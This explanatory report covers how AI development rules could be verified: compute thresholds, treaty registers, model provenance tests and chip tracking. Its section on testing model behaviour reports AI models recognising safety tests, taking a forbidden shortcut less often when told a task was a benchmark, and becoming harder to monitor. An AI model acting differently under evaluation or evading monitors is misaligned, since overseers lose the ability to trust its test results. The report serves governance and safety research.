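# Monitoring AI development: why software is hard to surveil, and what overhead imagery of data centres can show

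## What does a rule on AI development ask an outsider to check?

Monitoring AI development means finding out who is building powerful AI systems, with what resources, and whether the builders follow the rules. Such rules are new. The European Union and California now have laws that single out the largest AI models, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training any model above a fixed size.

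Rules on AI development need verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to a rule or an agreement without relying on its word alone. Existing regulations rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Satellites might help because the computers behind the largest models fill very large buildings, which can be photographed from orbit. Whether a photograph is useful depends on what the rule requires, and most of the rules use units that need some explanation.

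### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities roughly match or exceed those of the best models of its day. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI development. Data is the material the model learns from, much of it text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the code that sets the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Skilled people have to combine the three.

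The model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers run examples through the formula, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a vast number of times. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers usually then train it further for particular skills or manners, which is called fine-tuning or post-training. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training takes the most compute of any part of making a model, but inference can also take a lot when many copies of a popular model run at once, and the same chips can do either job.

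The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total for a frontier model is hard to picture. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction by a research institute that tracks AI hardware, xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years for that, if it had the memory. (FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled. The speed of a chip is in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, and mixing up the two is an easy mistake.)

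### From chips to megawatts

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of AI chips working together. These are processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The chips sit in servers, which are stacked in racks a little over two metres tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws around 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Machines outside the halls then release the heat to the air. The rest of an AI data centre is mostly its power supply, which comes from the grid or a power plant on the site, often both, with diesel generators for emergencies.

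Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the amount of any AI hardware that matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI counts at 8 bits, where an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second, while Scher and colleagues' treaty uses 16 bits, where it reaches 989 trillion. An H100 is one unit under both conventions, but a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 would be worth half as much under Epoch AI's convention as under the treaty's.

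For scale, the leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for xAI's Colossus 2 site in 2026.

Electricity is the other measure of size. IT power is the electricity that a data centre's computers can draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the peak power of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Companies usually publish ordinary PUE, an average over a period, which tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

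A statement like "this many chips need this many megawatts" can therefore mean several things. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server it sits in, including processors and storage. Its current method then adds 14 percent for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them, and finally applies the peak PUE. Worked through for H100s, the steps give:

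| What the figure counts | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 7 MW | 70 MW |
| Servers | 13 MW | 127 MW |
| All IT equipment (IT power) | 15 MW | 145 MW |
| Whole facility at peak | 17 to 20 MW | 174 to 203 MW |

So the largest answer is nearly three times the smallest, and none of them is wrong. The gap is somewhat narrower with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Epoch AI multiplies 1.53 for servers by 1.14 and 1.4 to get 2.44, so the GPUs account for only about two fifths of the building's power draw.

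Writers on treaties mostly count only the power that servers draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW. Both figures rest on an Nvidia server datasheet, but the second is rounded more coarsely. A workable rule of thumb is 10 to 13 MW for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, before adding the building's overhead.

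Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so newer chips need less power to match an H100's performance. These figures are also capacities, and actual consumption at the sites Epoch AI tracks typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because chips stand idle or need maintenance.

### The rules, and which of them are law

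Under the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, Commission guidelines set a rough threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports. A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk, so its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. The 10^25 threshold did not change with the 2026 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change this threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

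These duties have applied since August 2025, and the power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, that power includes demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for tests and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other parts of the Act will take full effect only in 2028.

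California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning and other material modifications count toward that total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers of these models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the law also provides for critical safety incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

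Neither law limits the size of model anyone may train. Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to file paperwork and take precautions, and checking starts from what the developer hands over. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large runs require compute to be allocated well in advance, so providers can tell beforehand that they will meet the threshold. Officials can then ask questions, and no step in this process requires anyone to look at a building. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

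The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no legal force, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was already used to train DeepSeek-V3, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

A rule about hardware backs up the limits on training. Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (worth around $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, and would update it at least every 90 days. The threshold of 16 is based on how long training would take. At peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need roughly two years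 for 10^24. Anyone trying to break the ban faster would need a larger cluster, which would have to be on the register.

The same arithmetic shows how long a site with 10,000 H100s would need to reach each threshold if the chips ran at their peak 16-bit speed. Real runs are well below peak speed, and at half of it the times would double.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Status, December 2026 | Time on 10,000 H100s |
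|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California) | Published safety framework, reporting | In force | 4 months |
| 10^25 (EU) | Risk assessment, notification | In force, enforceable | 12 days |
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | Ban | Proposal | 28 hours |
| 10^22 (Scher and colleagues) | Approval and monitoring | Proposal | 17 minutes |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found four that name a compute threshold. The outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s on the 16-bit count. For an outsider, the kind of limit matters more than the exact figure. A cap on speed, like a duty to register a cluster, applies to hardware that exists in some place, whereas a cap on total training compute applies to what the chips have computed over months, perhaps at several sites. Somebody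 who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been running can calculate only the maximum training done there, because the chips may have spent the whole time on inference.

The thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, which is why their draft treaty also restricts research on better algorithms. The concern in Brussels is the opposite, that a threshold set in 2023 now covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic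 risk (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). If they are right, whoever checks compliance will have to look for smaller and smaller computing clusters. A cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s already draws only about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of what one modern rack draws.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a treaty with a register came into force. Its inspectors would face two separate tasks, for which nuclear inspectors have long had names.

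Correctness means that what a party declared is true. Suppose a government declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Inspectors can visit and count the chips. Even from outside, the declaration would look doubtful if the site had cooling for 100 MW, because 10,000 H100s and their building need only about 20 MW.

Completeness means that the party left out nothing it had to declare. If the same government keeps another 10,000 H100s in a converted warehouse and does not declare them, its register is incomplete even if every line is accurate. The warehouse is an undeclared data centre, a facility that its owner has not reported although a rule requires it. A party can also leave out chips at a site it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) discusses checks that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms containing more chips.

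Completeness is harder to check than correctness, because inspectors have to search a whole country for undeclared sites rather than visit a known address. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search for hidden capacity is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as thresholds are lowered, and that if it fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the compute that its owners choose to show. The laws in force have the same gap on a smaller scale, because a regulator can test a report it receives but may not know about a model that was never reported.

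The most direct approach would be to observe the training itself or the weights it produces. Sastry and colleagues expect that to be difficult and consider hardware more promising, describing it as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain. The remaining questions are whether an outsider can monitor the software and, if not, whether they can monitor the data centres.

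## Why is AI software hard to surveil?

Monitoring AI development through the software itself would require finding out which models exist, who holds copies of them and how developers trained them. Researchers give several reasons why this is difficult. Some are inherent to software, while others arise because companies and governments keep their work secret, and an agreement could at least partly remove those.

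### Copies and ideas

A trained model can be copied over a network in minutes or hours. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number (one byte), is a 70-gigabyte file. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second moves 0.125 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes 560 seconds, a little over nine minutes. A model with a trillion weights would take about two and a quarter hours. The original stays where it was, so nobody finds anything missing afterwards. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everybody else.

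An owner who wants to keep the weights in one place has a fair chance of doing so. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it promising to use strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre and then to monitor that data centre closely. If the owner capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, copying the weights out would take six and a half days instead of nine minutes, which leaves some time to notice. But this works only if the owner cooperates. An inspector who distrusts the owner would have to show that no second copy exists on any disk anywhere, and no search could establish that.

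Copying makes any rule about who may possess a model very hard to enforce, but it matters less for a rule about training. Someone with a stolen or hidden copy avoids the original training run but still needs chips to run the model, and many more to train a successor.

Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because people can carry them in their heads. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before, so the advance came from the idea. Researchers take such ideas with them when they change employers, and inspectors cannot list what people know.

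Still, developers need compute to turn a new algorithmic idea into a trained model. Such ideas loosen a compute limit over time by reducing the compute needed for a given result. If that requirement falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over two years. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, which is inconvenient but does not require them to know what ideas researchers have had.

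### Code and data that look the same

Reading a developer's code may not reveal whether a training run is permitted, because permitted and forbidden runs can use exactly the same program. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training data needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With 2.5 trillion tokens, the total is 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would forbid. The two runs might differ only in one number in a settings file and in how long the chips are busy.

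The inspector could do this calculation too, provided that the developer shows the code and data it actually used. A developer who wants to cheat can prepare a clean set for inspection. One countermeasure is to re-run parts of the declared training and compare the results with copies of the model that the developer saved during training. Nobody yet has reliable tests for code and data designed to fool such a re-run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues) lists this among the open research problems.

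The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic. It counts the origin of training data among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future, and it suggests audit trails that are difficult to falsify. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anybody alters the file. A developer who deposits hashes of the data and intermediate weights during training cannot later alter these files undetected. However, hashes cannot prove that the developer recorded every run. The similarity of code and data is therefore a moderate obstacle for declared runs, which better tools and hardware records could reduce, but these tools cannot check undeclared runs.

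### What a finished model gives away

A model's weights show little about how a developer trained it. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model fills 70 gigabytes whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 20 trillion. Better performance suggests more compute, but it can also come from better data or better algorithms. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. The UN board judges its current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a frontier system's inner workings to other parties.

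Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, makes it even harder to infer training compute from a model's abilities. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes the risk that a developer can query a competitor's model at scale and reproduce its capabilities at a fraction of the original cost. An inspector who estimated the new model's training compute from its abilities would guess too high, because much of the compute behind those abilities went into the competitor's model.

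This obstacle almost completely blocks a rule that counts FLOP, but researchers have made real progress on tracing a model's ancestry.

### Reading software on somebody else's machine

Weights and code are stored on computers, and whoever controls a computer controls what an inspector sees on its screen. A government that invites inspectors to test a model can load a weaker one instead. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in checking evaluations is making sure the model being tested is the one the government actually uses.

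One proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code which both sides have approved. Nvidia offers a version for its GPUs called Confidential Computing. The protected area can measure which code and weights it has loaded and sign a statement of the result with a secret key stored in the chip. The inspector compares the signed statement from the test with one from everyday use. But anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. According to Scher and Thiergart, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a state with ample resources. Here the suspected cheat is a state, and it has the chip in its own building.

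Untrusted chip suppliers are another problem, which Baker and colleagues count among the severe security challenges for any check built into AI chips. The UN board would want several countries to audit hardware and software jointly for hidden backdoors. It reports that expert estimates for developing hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The two sides could instead move the software to a machine they both trust, in a data centre they build and guard together, though Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

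These problems are more serious between rival states than within one country. A domestic regulator can demand documents, question employees and fine a company that shows it the wrong model. Between rival states, having to trust the other side's machine can defeat an inspection entirely.

### Secrets

Inspection also exposes things the owner has good reason to protect. A company's weights are its product, and anyone who can read the whole file can usually copy it. A model may also have military uses that a government wants to keep secret. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers most acute where even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal something strategically important.

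Confidential Computing could also help here. The two sides agree on a test program that both can read. The developer supplies the model, the inspector supplies the test questions, and each learns only the final result. The board adds that this confidentiality is probably not secure against every attack a state could mount.

Some secrecy has more ordinary causes. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that developers may withhold their training data because they worry about copyright claims or about helping competitors. Inspectors then can't see the data, even when the developer has no forbidden run to hide. But developers can choose to disclose more. Many already publish their weights, and a few publish their training data too.

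### Tracing where a model came from

Once the weights are public, outsiders can compare them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models share an origin. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change the network's output. Developers set the weights at random before training, so there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in an independently trained one. But further training of an existing model leaves its units in the same order. The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second and checks whether their numbers match. It then computes a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.

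Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and identified all 69 related pairs. Their test worked even for Llemma, whose developers had trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

A cheat could defeat this version by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built another test that lines the units up before comparing them. It gives no exact p-values, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even when the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. The important gap is that the tests classify a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because they are designed to detect a shared random starting point.

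Knowing that Miqu-70B was built on Llama 2 does give a lower bound on its training compute. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so at six operations per weight per token, Miqu-70B took at least 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. How much training its developers added afterwards remains unknown, and a limit on further training, like the one in the draft treaty, would apply to that part.

Many models are available only as a service that answers questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether such a model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes, much as scholars trace a manuscript's descent through variants that its copies inherited. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method picks 40 on which the original model gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and on which an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. It then puts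 the 40 questions to the suspect model. In one illustration, a descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the original's answer on 39 of the 40, and an unrelated model did so on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the unrelated ones. Four earlier methods detected between 7 and 19 percent at the same false alarm rate. This comparison somewhat overstates Stemma's advantage, because the earlier methods perform poorly when the original and the suspect models receive questions in different formats. When both models received questions in the same plain format, the best earlier method reached 81.6 percent, compared with 89.8 percent for Stemma.

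Using Stemma for enforcement raises bigger concerns. The models tested had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who knew where the questions came from could alter the suspect's answers. False alarms could also outnumber correct matches. If an inspector checked 1,000 pairs of models and only 10 were related, at Stemma's error rates the inspector would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

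Kuditipudi and colleagues get much stronger statistical evidence by using more information about the original model, namely the order of its training data. Language models memorise recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled the training data at random, only a model derived from that particular run should predict the later examples systematically better. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined over 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, and in all but six cases the p-value was at most about 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. The three models that most clearly escaped detection had also become noticeably worse at predicting text.

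Kuditipudi and colleagues provide a rare example of an outsider catching an incorrect declaration from software alone. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a version of a dataset with duplicates removed. Their test strongly suggested that it was trained on the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60. The test was possible because Pythia's developers had published the training data and its order. For a closed model, the researchers propose that the developer disclose only part of the record, such as the order in which Wikipedia articles appeared. An agreement could plausibly require that.

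Work on detecting distillation is less mature. In Chen and Du's *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), an auditor trains one set of comparison models on the teacher's written reasoning and another only on reference answers, then checks which set the suspect model resembles. The test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but it was tried with only one small teacher model and one type of student. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that uses the student's weights and a list of candidate teachers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* relies on behaviour alone and describes itself as a first step.

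Nearly all of these methods start from a particular suspect model and one or more known candidate ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) relaxes this requirement the most, by returning a set of models that contains all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. But it can only choose from models the inspector already has. If a developer trains a new model from scratch and keeps it private, the inspector has neither a suspect nor an ancestor to work with.

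### Testing how a model behaves

A model's behaviour is easier to observe than its ancestry. Anyone with access to a model can set it tasks and see what it can do, and a regulator may care more about that than about FLOP. But recent models often recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema recounts that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. Situational awareness includes noticing tests. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), Constantin reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

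Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model performs. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the worry is that a model will behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them in the opposite direction.

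A small experiment by a pseudonymous writer fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which may be why it had an effect where OpenAI's plain announcement had none. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

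Anthropic's audits suggest that the problem is growing. According to cheema, the company found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. An inspector needs that information to correct for the effect, because its direction varies. OpenAI's six models looked worse under test, but Fable 5.2 looked better when it knew what was at stake.

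A related method is to have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. This requires access to the running model, so it is mainly a tool for developers and for testers they admit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of models before release show that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

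Tests can therefore prove to an outsider that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails may lack the ability, may have behaved differently because it was being tested, or may not be the model its owner actually uses.

### Asking the people who built it

Employees know things that are not recorded in any file, including whether there was a second training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, noting that both methods have strong precedent and can cover almost any claim, from how developers work to how many chips a factory made. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but are less sure of the results, which depend heavily on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

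Larger projects give inspectors more potential informants. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which require a substantial workforce. A cluster just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s might need only a handful of people, whom a government could select for loyalty. Reports by staff are also weakest in states that punish people who talk to foreigners, which is where inspectors need them most. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from such states, but no agreement on AI has tested these protections.

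### What an agreement could lift

Copying and the spread of ideas are inherent in software. A treaty cannot change that, and it cannot make a file of weights record the compute used to produce it. It can only require developers to keep separate records of that compute and let somebody check them.

Secrecy is the obstacle that governments can negotiate about. If they opened code, data, training logs and staff to inspectors, the inspectors could much more easily tell a permitted run from a forbidden one and confirm where a model came from. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet. Access would also expose secrets, a risk that a jointly guarded data centre could reduce but probably not eliminate. Negotiation could only partly address the need to trust the owner's machine, because this is an engineering problem that may or may not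 have a solution, and building the solution would itself take cooperation.

All these concessions apply only to models and machines that their owners have disclosed. If a model is hidden, inspectors have no logs to read, no service to query, and perhaps nobody willing to talk to them. But its developers still need chips, and the chips need electricity and cooling.

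## Why are chips and data centres thought easier to watch, and does the argument hold?

Anyone can copy a model in minutes, but making another AI chip takes a factory that very few companies know how to run. The best-known case for watching hardware, by Sastry and colleagues, rests on that difference. Their case is strong for large numbers of new chips but weaker for small clusters and chips already sold, and it leaves open what any given chip is computing.

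### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers need very large amounts of compute to build frontier models.
2. Compute on that scale is detectable, because it takes up space and draws a lot of power.
3. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
4. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
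5. Only a few companies can make the chips.

Therefore compute is a better handle for governing AI than data, algorithms or finished models, which lack most of these properties.

Two trends support the first premise. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. But the premise has exceptions. For example, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised military system could be dangerous without using much compute.

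To show that data centres are detectable, the researchers cite Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s, whose servers alone would draw more than 25 MW. A site like that needs building permits and a grid connection, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk. They concede that some owners could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility.

Chips are excludable because a chip can do only so much work at once. An owner who finds a hacker using a cluster can remove the hacker and regain the whole cluster, but cannot take back a file the hacker has copied. Governments have had little success restricting ideas. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

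The contrast on quantifiability is sharpest with talent. Ten thousand H100s have a known top speed, but nobody has a comparable measure for ten thousand researchers, and citation counts are a poor substitute. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
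| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" for detectability assumes a large cluster. A single server with eight chips is about as hard to spot as other office equipment.

### How an AI chip is made

As of November 2026, nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designs the chip and sends the design to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which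 is very fast and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package.

Packaging looks like the best stage at which to count AI chips. A count of TSMC's wafers would include many made for phones and other products unrelated to AI. But Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, so an inspector who counted packages as they left an advanced packaging plant would count mostly AI chips.

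The main exception is Huawei, which has its chips made through a separate supply chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. Huawei's chips accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, and they are also slower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

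### How many chips have a known owner

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to unspecified owners in China and 3.4 million to other owners, including some known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

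Other Epoch AI figures, which measure computing power rather than chips, show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

The ownership figures are estimates made without tracking individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then divides them among buyers using disclosures and news of large purchases. China's total leaves out smuggled chips, though these are presumably counted under other owners, since the overall count comes from sales. The figures also don't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million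 chips.

The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, about 60 percent of the computing power in existence at the end of 2026 would have been sold after the count ended.

For a chip register to work, the manufacturer would have to record each chip as it left the factory, and every later owner would have to report where it went, until it reached a known building. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of this kind in 2024, and most of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one.

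### Why follow chips rather than search for buildings?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Their first reason is that a state could split a forbidden training run among many modest sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect a government could hide that load.

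Scher and Thiergart's second reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that over 80 percent of data centre power went to other work. Inspecting every large site would therefore waste effort, and it would antagonise governments because some of the buildings run classified networks. Finally, watching fewer than 20 fabrication plants is easier than searching a country. They would still monitor data centre construction, and they think this alone may be enough for a regulator overseeing domestic companies.

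Inspectors could visit installed chips to count them and leave cameras behind. Alternatively, servers in known places could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. The weak point is again the key, which a cheat could extract and put in another device where the chip is supposed to be.

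### The same result for less compute

The first premise becomes weaker every year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model about threefold annually, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 two years later. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. Together these trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability almost fourfold annually.

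The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Running at peak speed for a year, such a cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 operations, one twentieth of 10^25. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they close that gap in a little under three years. By then, an unregistered cluster could do in a year what takes 10^25 operations today. Real clusters run slower, but running at half of peak speed adds only about eight months. If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, the gap could close much sooner.

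One reply is that better algorithms help everybody, so whoever has the most compute will probably still have the most capable models. That is enough for a rule about the most advanced systems of the day, but it does not help with a rule meant to keep a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of reach.

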